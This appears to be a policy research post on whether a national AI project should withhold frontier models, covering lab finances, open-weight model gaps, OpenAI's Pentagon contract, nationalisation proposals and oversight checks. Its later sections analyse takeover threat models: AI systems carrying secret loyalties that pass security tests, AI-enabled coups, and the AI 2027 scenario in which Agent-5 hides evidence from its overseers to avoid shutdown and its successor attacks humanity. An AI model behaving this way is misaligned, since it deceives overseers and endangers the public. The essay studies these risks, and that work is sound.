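Labs have a strong reason to keep selling. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it committed to buying $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft over an undisclosed period, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. It needs money from customers or investors to pay for this, and investors mostly invest because they expect it to have customers.

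Investors notice when a government limits customers' access to a lab's models. After the White House asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, the venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called the change "hugely bearish" for AI companies (Axios, *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026). The three-week loss of Fable 5 was also expensive for Anthropic, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026), and critics argued that it gave Chinese developers time to catch up.

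A government could cover the cost itself, and Aschenbrenner expects Congress to approve trillions of dollars. With public funding, the labs would lose their main reason to serve the public. But as long as private money covers most of the cost, officials who cut off customers would also cut off the income that pays for the race. The need for that income is probably the strongest protection civilian users have.

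They also have political allies. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, warned in June that restricting access departed from the strategy Trump had set a year earlier of winning the race by encouraging innovation. Aaron Levie, head of the software company Box, told Axios that labs had advanced quickly because they kept overtaking one another. Others wanted the government involved but asked for clear rules, so the dispute was partly about how officials decide, not only whether they should.

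### Open models follow a few months behind

A government that keeps the best American models from the public cannot easily block access to foreign ones. In July the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model. Chen (2026), in *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*, pointed out that the launch came a month after Fable 5 disappeared from the market. In one set of independent tests, by Vals AI, Kimi K3 ranked second to Fable 5 and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

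*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap in days. For each open model, it counted the days between the first time a publicly available closed model scored at least as well on a common index and the release of the open model's weights. Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, only because another 29 days had passed. It scored 337, against 368 for the leader, Claude Fable 5.2. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

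Other estimates put open models further behind. Epoch AI estimated an average gap of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of roughly four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, where developers cannot see the questions in advance. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi guessed that Kimi K3 was about six months behind and thought it would do worse in practical work than on benchmarks. A reasonable range is two to ten months, though the lower figures probably understate the gap in ordinary use.

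If a national project had frozen public access at the level of early December 2026, open models might have caught up with the frozen products during 2027. Customers could then have gotten better results from a rival's model, and the freeze would mainly have hurt American companies.

But this limit on withholding could weaken. Raschka compared open models with closed ones on public sale, and labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Open models may also depend on public access to closed ones, because developers can train a model on a better model's answers, which is called distillation. thezvi thinks Moonshot distilled Claude, but that this was far from the whole explanation for Kimi K3's performance. If a project stopped selling its best models, developers elsewhere would have fewer good answers to train on, and the gap might grow.

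Open models also need chips. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so few households or small firms could run it themselves. Most would have to rent access to it from a company with a data centre. Aschenbrenner wants the Project to "use every GPU we can find", and if that meant taking chips from commercial data centres, few might be left to run Kimi K3.

Governments worry most about hacking, and the evidence on how well Chinese models do it is contradictory. Axios reported in June that two security evaluations had found Chinese systems level with the best American ones. A British test of Kimi K3 found it far behind, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. The results may depend on which models and tasks the evaluators chose. If the British result is typical, withholding the best models could keep hacking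 tools from the public for longer than the gap in general ability suggests, while open models would still give firms much of what they need for office work.

### States that want wide use

China's "AI Plus" programme aims to spread AI through the whole economy. The State Council, China's cabinet, published the plan in August 2025. It covers science, industry, consumer goods, public services, government and international cooperation, and it supports open-source development. The government wants new smart devices and AI agents to be in use across more than 70 per cent of their potential market by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030.

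Those targets are loose, since a phone with an AI assistant might count as much as a reorganised factory, and they are only plans. Still, they suggest a different course from the one in *AI 2027*, where almost all of China's AI computing power ends up with one national collective. A government could spread ordinary models widely while a secret programme worked on stronger ones, but the programme could not use the chips that were running AI in factories.

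The Genesis Mission, which US officials compare to the Manhattan Project, is mostly about science. Trump launched it in November 2025 to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade (McKenzie, 2025). According to Tech Policy Press, the executive order prioritises advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum information science and semiconductors. The Department of Energy runs the mission and is building a shared platform of supercomputers, scientific data and AI tools.

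By July 2026 the mission had grown to 20 agencies, 33 research challenges and more than $5 billion in federal commitments, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026). One challenge will use veterans' medical and genetic records to train models that detect disease risk earlier. Another is meant to speed up the design, testing and certification of parts for conventional and nuclear weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Agencies Commit More Than $5B for Genesis Mission*. The Defense Department expects to contribute over $200 million in the 2026 financial year and more than $1.3 billion in the next. If both sums count towards the total, the military is supplying roughly 30 per cent.

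The companies are partners in this work but remain independent. In October, eleven of them pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing resources, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $200 million from OpenAI and $150 million each from Anthropic and Google, according to MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission*. Companies also outnumbered universities and national laboratories in the first 278 team awards, according to FedScoop's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits*. Large teams had to include a private partner to apply, however, so this is weaker evidence of enthusiasm than it seems.

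Genesis shows that a state can organise AI for civilian ends without taking models off the market. But it is a poor substitute for a market, because its users are researchers whose projects the agencies have approved. An ordinary firm cannot use it for everyday work such as handling invoices. The public would benefit by receiving what the machines produce, as the St Louis hospital did from Oak Ridge. Genesis's federal funding is also only about a fiftieth of OpenAI's commitment to Microsoft.

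Some of Trump's allies want the government to push labs towards wider use. In an opinion piece for Townhall, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute proposed a second White House accord, under which each lab would devote at least 75 per cent of its computing power to serving businesses, researchers and the public. Thayer cites an estimate that the labs now use less than 40 per cent of their computing power to run their models, but doesn't name its source. The proposal would also need to define carefully what counts as serving these users, because a lab that runs thousands of AI researchers in its own data centre is running models without serving any customers.

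### Private labs already hold models back

Private labs can also withhold models from the public. In 2019, OpenAI at first released only a weaker version of its GPT-2 language model because it feared misinformation, a worry that looks overblown in hindsight, according to Understanding AI. The engineer Chip Huyen doubted at the time that the staged release was useful, since others could easily replicate the work, but thought it might set a precedent, according to The Decoder. Labs then released their main models fairly freely until 2026.

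| Date in 2026 | Model or ability | Who could use it | What the public got |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic's Mythos Preview | Selected companies and organisations | Fable 5 in June, with stronger safeguards |
| June | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | About 20 companies approved by the government | Wider access in later stages |
| August | Anthropic's "Model 2" | Anthropic's staff | No release planned |
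| September | The strongest hacking abilities of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Trusted testers | The rest of the model |

Only the GPT-5.6 preview came at the government's request. Model 2 is the clearest case of internal deployment. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff used it "heavily" for coding, AI agent work and data production, and found it noticeably better than Mythos 5 at many tasks. Anthropic explained that it routinely trains exploratory models it does not intend to sell. The case shows that staff had a better model than customers did, but not that Anthropic thought the model too dangerous for customers.

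Axios's 24 November report suggests a larger gap. More than two dozen people familiar with discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic described unreleased models that were far more capable than the public ones and hard to control in tests. Employees were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. Another option was to offer the models only through business, scientific and mathematical applications, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. Most of the evidence comes from unnamed insiders, but Axios also gave a concrete example, in which a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased Claude, whose next problem only Anthropic chooses, to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

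The companies partly confirmed the account. OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases. It had disclosed on 18 November that it had paused some training and delayed GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even when that was costly.

Competition limits how long a private lab can delay releasing a model. In August, OpenAI was slowing the release of GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. In September it concluded that the model did have them, restricted those abilities and released the rest within days. A lab that waits much longer risks losing customers to its rivals. A merged national project would lose far fewer customers, and could keep a model like Astra to itself until foreign or open models caught up.

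## Who would decide on the rollout, and who could stop it?

Deploying a model involves deciding who gets access, when they get it, what they may use it for and whose computers it runs on. Somebody also needs the power to withdraw the model. One organisation can hold all these powers, as OpenBrain does at the start of *AI 2027*, or a company and a government can divide them.

In the table below, the private-lab column draws on the contracts and disputes of 2026. The other columns are partly guesswork, because no such project exists and most proposals don't specify these details.

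| Decision | Private lab with state contracts | Joint venture | State-run project | Allied project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets access? | The lab, though officials can cut off foreigners and press for a staged release | Companies and officials together | Officials | Partner governments together |
| For which uses? | The armed forces for military work, within the law and the contract; the lab for the rest | Officials for military work, probably the companies for commercial work | Officials, within the law | Each partner for its own forces, unless they agree on common limits |
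| When? | The lab, sometimes under pressure from officials | A joint board | The project's head or the president | A joint board, perhaps with vetoes |
| On whose computers? | The lab's, a cloud provider's or the government's | Shared data centres | The state's | Secure sites in one or more partner countries |
| Who can withdraw it? | The lab, if it runs the model or the contract allows it | Whoever controls the data centres | The government alone | The host country, and any partner whose consent the system needs in order to run |

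Whoever runs the computers can enforce a limit or switch the model off. Everyone else has to rely on a promise.

### What OpenAI kept and what it gave up

OpenAI agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks on 27 February 2026, hours after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's. OpenAI accepted that the Pentagon may use its models for "all lawful purposes", a phrase Anthropic had refused. A Pentagon spokesman had said that no company would "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions", in a statement quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations.

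OpenAI kept several other decisions for itself. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company runs the models only in the cloud and does not install them on devices such as drones. It operates its own filters, and engineers with security clearances work alongside the government's staff. The Pentagon's intelligence agencies, including the NSA, would need a separate agreement. According to Goldman's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (2026), Altman told employees the government would not force OpenAI to make a model do a task the model had refused.

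The Pentagon makes decisions about military operations. According to Business Today (2026), Altman told staff that they might think a strike on Iran was good and an invasion of Venezuela bad, but "You don't get to weigh in on that". He said Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had final operational control.

It is unclear how firmly OpenAI's contract limits the Pentagon. The contract bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. In *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*, Kahn (2026) quoted Charles Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who pointed out that the department can change its policies whenever it wants. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the policies as they stood when the company signed. Bullock thought the limits on surveillance looked firmer, but said nobody could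 judge them without the full contract. OpenAI says government rules prevent it from publishing the full contract because the deal covers a classified system.

OpenAI can end the contract if the Pentagon breaks its terms, but it would first have to notice the breach, which is one reason for keeping the filters and the cleared staff. Katrina Mulligan, an OpenAI executive, argued that usage policies alone guarantee nothing, and that Anthropic had relied on them because its classified models had fewer built-in safeguards. Mulligan was defending OpenAI against a competitor, but the general point is sound, because a lab that hands over a copy of a model and has no further access to it cannot tell whether anyone is following its rules.

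According to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*, someone also asked Mulligan whether the contract would require OpenAI to give the Pentagon access to any AGI it built. "No," Mulligan answered. "We control which models we deploy." Mulligan was talking about one contract, and within four months OpenAI was limiting the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. OpenAI could still refuse, but its bargaining power depended on officials wanting its models more than a rival's. Altman told staff he hoped OpenAI would have the best models, so that the government would work with it "even if our safety stack annoys them".

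### Elected governments or company boards?

Aschenbrenner argues for giving these powers to the state. He notes that democracies already put elected governments in charge of weapons that could kill most of the population, and he expects superintelligence to be the most powerful weapon of all, at least at first. Situational Awareness says it would be more radical to bet on private chief executives becoming benevolent dictators. Aschenbrenner warns that one of them might use superintelligence to overthrow the government, and that labs' internal controls are so weak that an unvetted employee could misuse it unnoticed. He concedes that the American armed forces could seize power too, but says the country does not guard against this by letting private companies keep their own nuclear arsenals.

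His remark that the labs' governance collapsed when first tested seems to refer to OpenAI. In November 2023 its nonprofit board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and Altman was back within five days. The board had the legal power to remove him but could not enforce its decision. Even so, the accord that Trump and the labs signed in September 2026 makes a committee of each company's board responsible for making sure problems are fixed.

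Altman has expressed some sympathy for state control. In a public question session after the Pentagon deal, he said he had long thought "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", though he didn't expect one on the current trajectory. Kahn reports that Altman was surprised that so many critics trusted unelected executives more than officials who answer to Congress and the voters. Altman said he was terrified of AI companies acting as if they had more power than the government, and would also be terrified of a government that approved mass domestic surveillance. He was defending a contract that left military decisions to officials, so he had a reason to stress the officials' legitimacy.

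The argument from democracy is a strong case against private control of a superweapon, but a weaker case for limiting the elected leader's power over it. The nuclear chain of command is designed to stop a thief or a rogue general, but the president can order a launch without anyone else's agreement. A national project that copied this arrangement might let one person decide who gets superintelligence and how they use it.

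Aschenbrenner would like The Project's key officials to need Senate confirmation, which would give Congress a say before they took charge. But the vote wouldn't cover their later decisions, and a president can dismiss most senior officials at will. Federal law also generally lets a president fill a vacant post with an acting official for 210 days, which is longer than the gap of about six months between Agent-3 and Agent-4 in *AI 2027*.

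### The argument over nationalisation in 2026

In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues from the left for state ownership of the labs. He calls it a question of sovereignty and says the owners should get nothing for their companies. He argues that most people cannot see inside the labs and have to guess whether the labs are building an extinction machine or committing fraud. He cites an Anthropic researcher who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent and still works at the company.

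Ackerman also attacks a bill that Anthropic drafted. By his account, it would let regulators block a model's release only if the model risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage. He reads these thresholds as permission for any lesser harm. The bill also implies that Anthropic would accept a legal power to stop a release, which Congress has not yet given any official.

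Ackerman's earlier Forever Wars piece, *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, argues that only the state has enough power to match the AI billionaires, and proposes using the Defense Production Act. This legal route is weak because the Act's power to requisition property has lapsed, and the Constitution requires just compensation when the government takes private property. A reader pointed out to Ackerman that France made huge payments to industry when it nationalised companies in the 1980s. Even a lawful takeover would not resolve his other worry, that AI is becoming embedded in the security state, and the president would then control both the armed forces and the models.

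Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Nathan Sanders would nationalise the labs only if investors abandoned them. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, published on Schneier on Security, proposes public laboratories whose models would be open and subject to democratic oversight. These labs would try to make AI as useful to society as possible, and would drop the goal of replacing humans with AGI. Their plan is almost the opposite of The Project, because the state would own the labs in order to give the public access. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI labs. In 2026, though, investors looked unlikely to abandon the US labs. OpenAI's March funding round had valued it at $852 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*.

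Politicians talked more about sharing the profits. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50 per cent tax on the largest AI companies, paid in shares, and Trump suggested that the public might receive "pieces" of them, according to the Cato Institute (2026). Altman proposed that every leading lab put 5 per cent of its shares into a fund like Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth. None of these plans would necessarily change who decides on the rollout.

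Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute opposes all of these plans. He sees markets as a process of discovery, in which companies find out what works by competing. If the government became an owner, officials would choose which firms to support and which technical approaches to develop. Thierer would rather address the problems through taxes and regulations that apply to everyone. His argument about discovery is a good one for ordinary products, since nobody in Washington knows in advance how an accountant or a hospital will use a new model. It is weaker if the model is also a weapon, because a government may not want companies and their customers to discover every use for it.

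Some people in the industry thought the labs could bring nationalisation on themselves. Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, said it would follow if Silicon Valley both took away white-collar jobs and refused to help the armed forces (Futurism). Palantir sells to the Pentagon, so Karp gains when other companies cooperate with the military.

In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard (2026), a former engineer at a frontier lab, thinks the government could probably change the law if it wanted a lab badly enough, but focuses more on what would happen next. A state can seize a steel foundry and keep its furnaces running, but much of a lab's value lies in what its researchers know, and they can resign.

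### What disappears when the labs merge

OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon is a small example of what outsiders can do when they have alternatives. Critics campaigned for ChatGPT users to switch to Claude, which became the most downloaded free app in Apple's App Store. OpenAI employees had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, and one of them publicly called the contract's extra restrictions "window dressing". Critics also asked whether military intelligence could use the models to analyse commercially available phone-location data. Mulligan conceded that OpenAI could not stop an agency from buying such data. On 2 March, three days after the deal, OpenAI announced new wording that forbids the deliberate tracking of Americans with purchased data. The company did not credit the campaign, but the pressure probably helped.

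With only one project, those customers would have had no comparable product to switch to. Forethought's 2024 research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* describes how a merger would concentrate power. The single project would hold more resources than any lab does now. It would also have no rivals with the expertise to spot misconduct and a reason to expose it.

The rest of the world would get weaker AI, because a single project wouldn't have the incentive that competing companies have to sell better products sooner, to more people and for less money. Forethought thinks this would leave outsiders with much less power, since the systems it has in mind are far more capable than today's chatbots.

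The project would also grow closer to the government. The president's time is limited, so several labs would each keep some distance from the White House, while a single lab would get much more of the president's attention and more of the state's other resources. The government and the project would then be less able to check each other.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines the worst outcome. People who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, including soldiers to carry out orders and officials to keep the country running. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways in which advanced AI could remove that need:

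- A head of state or a general could replace people with AI systems that are loyal only to that leader.
- The leaders of an AI project could build secret loyalties into systems that pass security tests. Military robots might behave normally until enough of them were in service, and then carry out a coup.
- A few senior people could keep the best abilities in hacking, weapons design, strategy and persuasion for themselves, and use them to gain power until they could take over.

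Aschenbrenner trusts the American state partly because its generals would refuse illegal orders, yet he expects superintelligent agents to be in charge of the armed forces soon after the intelligence explosion. Replacing people with loyal machines would undermine his argument, because an illegal order might then never reach a person who could refuse it.

A single project would also make the other two routes easier. Forethought points out that fewer independent experts would be able to find a secret loyalty. The project's leaders could also keep their best system to themselves more easily, since no competitor would have anything similar and there would be no commercial pressure to sell it. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, a protection that would end if the labs merged. The Pentagon had approved eight providers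 for its most highly classified networks by May 2026.

Careful design could reduce the danger. Forethought suggests a project that does only the first, most expensive stage of training and the safety tests. The project would have to share models close to its best with private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell access. The law could forbid the project from lobbying politicians, buying advertising or investing in the media. But a monopoly, unlike a company that needs to keep its customers to survive, would serve them only as long as the rules held. Forethought had seen no plan that would clearly stop a very powerful project from ignoring its rules.

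Even with several labs, one could reach the intelligence explosion well ahead of the rest, and its chief executive could gain the kind of power that worries Aschenbrenner. Forethought proposes limiting the leader's advantage. The government could make the leading lab offer cheap access to models close to its best, and sell its competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power. The government would have to be strong enough to impose these terms on the world's most powerful company, but willing to leave it privately owned.

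Forethought's best guess is that a single project would probably be worse, though it is very uncertain. The answer depends partly on how likely AI is to escape human control, and Forethought puts the risk of doom from misaligned AI below 10 per cent. Someone with a much higher estimate might accept more concentrated power if a merger slowed the race, but Forethought doubts it would, because China might speed up in response.

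### Which checks would work in secret, and within weeks?

Most checks on a government depend on somebody finding out what officials have done while there is still time to object. A secret project during an intelligence explosion would make it hard to find out what officials had done and hard to object in time.

American courts can act fairly fast when the facts are public. President Truman seized the country's steel mills on 8 April 1952, during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him 55 days later. In 2026 Judge Rita Lin suspended the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic after 27 days. Even that pace might be too slow in the race scenarios. *AI 2027* gives a progress multiplier of 25 for August 2027, at which a lab would do nearly four years' worth of research on algorithms in 55 days.

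Secrecy makes courts far slower, because people cannot easily sue over something they don't know about. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was intercepting their messages. Edward Snowden's leaks that June revealed that the government was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. A federal appeals court found that programme unlawful in May 2015, nine years after a secret court first approved it. A customer whose AI model the government withdrew would notice at once and could sue, but someone harmed by a model the government kept secret probably could not.

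Congress can cut off money, but it paid for most of the Manhattan Project without knowing what it was buying. In 1943 Truman, then a senator, led a committee investigating waste in war production. When the committee asked about a huge plant in Washington state, the secretary of war asked him to drop the matter, and he did. The army was building the plant to make plutonium for the bomb. Truman got a full account of the bomb only after he became president in April 1945. Congress now has intelligence committees, but a president can choose to tell only eight congressional leaders about the most sensitive covert operations, and those leaders have no veto.

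Legislators would have more influence if they wrote the rules before a project began. Alan Rozenshtein argued in Lawfare that Congress should set the rules for military AI, instead of leaving them to the Pentagon or Anthropic. A law could require several people to approve each new use of a model, or require the project to give access to a rival team of evaluators. The law would already be in force when a crisis came, so Congress would not have to pass one within weeks, although officials could still break it in secret.

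Inspectors with security clearances could see what the project was doing, but American presidents have found inspectors easy to remove. Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025 without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. In September 2025 a judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but declined to reinstate the inspectors. The defence secretary can also block some investigations by the Pentagon's inspector general on national security grounds, though Congress must be notified.

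A board with a vote could stop a deployment faster than an inspector who can only report on it. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes such a board for training runs and for expanding what a system may do. The Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* acts quickly enough, but it votes 6–4, so the decision would be reversed if two members of the majority switched sides.

Britain, as an ally, had a formal veto over American use of the atomic bomb. In the secret Quebec Agreement of August 1943, the two countries promised not to use the bomb against anyone else without each other's consent. Britain consented on 4 July 1945, before the first test. A refusal would hardly have stopped the Americans, who had the bombs and the aircraft. Most members of Congress did not know about the agreement when they passed the 1946 law that cut off nuclear cooperation with Britain. Britain gave up the veto in 1948.

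Belfield argues that an allied partnership could be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than a project run by one country or by big technology companies. For that to work, the partners would probably need more control over the rollout than Britain had over the use of the atomic bomb in 1945. A partner that housed one of the data centres could switch it off. The partners could also divide the digital key that unlocks the model's weights, so that nobody could start the model alone. Each safeguard could cause delays in an emergency, and a government that feared losing a race might not accept that risk.

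*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes spreading ownership instead of military control. Companies with shareholders in many countries would develop AGI within a framework set by a government, with better protection against expropriation. Foreign investors would then have a financial interest in the outcome, but little chance of stopping a secret deployment, because shareholders rarely vote on a company's day-to-day decisions.

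China could also be a limited outside check. The Cairo Review reports that a dialogue on governing frontier models was under discussion at the presidential summit in Beijing in mid-May 2026, mainly because of Mythos. Such talks could cover thresholds for releasing a model and crisis communication, but they would do little about deployments that neither side disclosed.

Staff know the facts first and can act within days. In *AI 2027*, a leaked memo leads the White House to set up the Oversight Committee. About 100 OpenAI employees and 856 at Google signed the open letter of early 2026. It urged both companies to refuse to let the government use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight (Slashdot). People who build a secret weapon have fewer options. In July 1945, the physicist Leo Szilard and dozens of colleagues petitioned Truman not to use the bomb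 on Japan without first publishing surrender terms and giving Japan a chance to accept. The petition went through official channels and apparently never reached Truman. Another physicist, Joseph Rotblat, had left Los Alamos in late 1944 after learning that Germany had given up on a bomb, but he had to keep the reason from his colleagues.

Researchers who can resign still have some power over a project that needs them. That power would shrink as AI took over their work, as happens at OpenBrain in *AI 2027*.

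The fastest check might be a model that refuses illegal orders, which would work even in a secret project and need no hearing or vote. Davidson and colleagues want developers to build in rules against helping with a coup. But the model would have to judge what was illegal, sometimes from very little information, and a mistake in wartime could get people killed. The Pentagon has already objected to something similar, and its fear that Claude would refuse authorised tasks helped it win in the appeals court in September. Anthropic could at least keep its restrictions and lose the Pentagon's business. A state-run project would train its own models, so the officials meant to be restrained could order the engineers to remove that safeguard.

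## Does the danger in these scenarios require wide use of AI?

A national project that kept its best model from the public would prevent a good deal of misuse, but it would protect much less against a model that was dangerous even when only its makers and a few officials used it. Whether secrecy makes AI safer depends largely on which danger is bigger.

### Many small risks or one large one

Suppose that N organisations use a model, and that each use has a small chance q of causing a disaster, perhaps because a customer is malicious or an engineer connects the model badly. If the uses are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − q)^N. If q is 1 in 10,000, a number chosen for illustration, the risk is 0.2 per cent for 20 users, 9.5 per cent for 1,000 and 63 per cent for 10,000. If AI risk works like this, a government can reduce it a lot by limiting the number of users.

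Alternatively, a single system might be capable enough, and have enough authority, to cause a catastrophe by itself. If the chance of this is 5 per cent with 20 users, it is still 5 per cent with 10,000. The chance depends on what the system would try to do, which networks, weapons and money it can reach, and how readily powerful people act on its advice.

The same model can pose both kinds of risk. If the two are independent, the total risk is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)^N. A national project lowers N by shutting out customers, but it may well raise p, because a government that has spent heavily on a strategic weapon will want to use it for important work. The numbers below are invented.

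| Arrangement | Users (N) | Risk per user (q) | Risk from the most trusted system (p) | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open market | 1,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 10.4% |
| National project, wide authority | 20 | 0.01% | 12% | 12.2% |
| National project, limited authority | 20 | 0.01% | 3% | 3.2% |

The project with wide authority removes nearly all the risk from ordinary users, yet it is slightly more dangerous than the open market. With these figures, a project is safer than the market only if it keeps p below about 10 per cent. Nobody knows the real values, and a different q would change that threshold considerably.

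Barnett and Scher make a similar comparison in words. They rate the risk of misuse as high if the government leaves AI companies mostly alone, and low under a US National Project, which would limit the spread of dangerous models. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as high in both cases. They also think the national project would make war and a lasting bad regime more likely. These ratings are their own judgements, but they illustrate how a project could reduce the risk of misuse without reducing the risk of losing control.

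The formula for many users also assumes that failures are independent, which is a poor assumption for copies of one model. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain runs 400,000 copies of Agent-5, which share a memory bank and work together almost as a single mind. If each copy had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, a disaster would be practically certain. But if training gave the model a hidden goal, every copy would have it. If the chance of that is 5 per cent, the risk of disaster is about 5 per cent however many copies the company runs.

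The two kinds of risk call for different precautions. Tests before public release make sense if most of the danger comes from customers. METR recommends that labs also test for dangerous abilities before they use a model widely in-house. It points out that society already requires strict security from people who study dangerous pathogens, long before anyone has a product to sell. Even if a lab stops selling or using a model, a thief can still steal the weights unless the lab deletes them.

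### Deep use and wide use

Wide use means many people or organisations use a model. Deep use means its users let it do a lot with little checking, and would find it hard to stop using it. A million accountants who ask a model to check invoices are using it widely, but any of them can ignore its answer. A defence ministry uses a model deeply if the model guards the ministry's network, drafts its orders and summarises the intelligence that the minister reads, even if only fifty people have accounts.

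In *AI 2027*, senior officials have come to rely deeply on Agent-5 by December 2027, months before the public gets access to it. The narrator, looking back, calls that December "probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance" of controlling their future.

Officials could probably still "pull the plug" that December. In August, the government and OpenBrain had agreed on an emergency shutdown system for data centres where anyone detected something suspicious. But Agent-5 makes sure that no evidence appears that would alarm the Oversight Committee, and officials have come to depend on it so much that losing it would feel like losing a laptop and a best friend at once. They are therefore very unlikely to shut it down.

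The takeover comes about two and a half years later, in mid-2030, after robots and factories have spread well beyond the first special economic zones. Agent-5's successor, Consensus-1, attacks humanity with biological weapons, which would not by themselves require millions of robots. The robots matter more afterwards, because an AI that killed the people who run power stations and chip factories would soon stop working unless robots took over their jobs. In *AI 2027*'s summary, the AI therefore waits to attack until there are enough robots.

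The scenario needs deep use of AI by a few institutions first and industrial use on an enormous scale later. The second stage is wide in that it covers a lot of land and produces a lot of goods, but it does not involve many independent users. A single AI runs the American zones. The public release in mid-2028 helps by making people richer and more trusting, but it is probably not essential to the plot.

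In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, *AI 2027* co-author Scott Alexander gives a reason why AI might reach the first stage while most of the economy had barely changed. He separates bottlenecks on AI itself, such as a shortage of computing power, from bottlenecks on automation, such as regulation or the time it takes to build a factory. If both are severe, AI gets a little better, automates a little more of the economy, and the proceeds pay for further improvement, over decades. *AI 2027* disputes the first kind of bottleneck, on the grounds that better researchers can get more out of the same chips. If that is right, a superintelligence could exist in a few data centres while hospitals and factories still worked much as before.

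### Could either stage happen without the other?

Deep use could do terrible damage without the robots. Kokotajlo and colleagues think Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup in December 2027. In their scenario, it holds back only because the risk of failure is too high. In 2028, it warns American commanders of Chinese threats that include an AI-assisted nuclear first strike. If the commanders had responded by attacking first, they could have started a nuclear war without any robot factories.

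Deep use alone would less easily lead to human extinction. An AI that wanted to survive and keep working would have a strong reason to wait for the robots before killing people, as Consensus-1 does. This delay gives some protection against such an AI, but much less against one that misjudged its position or had a goal that did not require it to survive.

It is less clear that the industrial stage could lead to a takeover without the political one. Governments create the zones by waiving their rules because their AI advisers have convinced them of a military emergency. When the robot economy later needs land where people live, Consensus-1 gets permission easily because it has already captured government and the media. A legislature with independent advice could refuse, or at least send inspectors.

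Ordinary firms might still build robots in large numbers without any of this. If they all bought the same model to run the robots, and that model had a hidden goal, it could gain control over much of the economy even if no minister had ever consulted it. Wide use would then have added up to deep use. Using models from several companies would make this less likely, but that safeguard fails in one case in *AI 2027*, where the American and Chinese AIs agree to support each other against the humans despite having different goals.

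The slowdown ending offers a rough comparison, since robot production reaches the same scale several months earlier without an AI takeover. The difference is that OpenBrain has replaced Agent-4 with models that do what its leaders and the government want. What a small committee does with such power is still a problem, but the comparison suggests that the factories are dangerous mainly if something hostile already runs them. This evidence is limited because the scenario is fiction and its outcome was invented.

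Slow diffusion would help by giving people more time to notice that something was wrong. Suppose officials had a 3 per cent chance each month of discovering that Agent-5 was working against them and shutting it down. Their total chance over the 30 months from December 2027 to mid-2030 would be 60 per cent. If building the robot economy took twice as long, it would be 84 per cent. But if Agent-5's control of the evidence cut the monthly chance to 0.1 per cent, the same extra time would raise the total only from 3 to 6 per cent. These numbers are invented too, but they illustrate that years of delay in the factories help much only if somebody can still find out the truth.

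### Limiting what a system may do

People who expect AI to spread slowly can reply that a government with a powerful model doesn't have to give it authority. Governments and armies are organisations too, and a general can keep an unproven tool away from the missiles, just as a hospital may keep one away from its patients.

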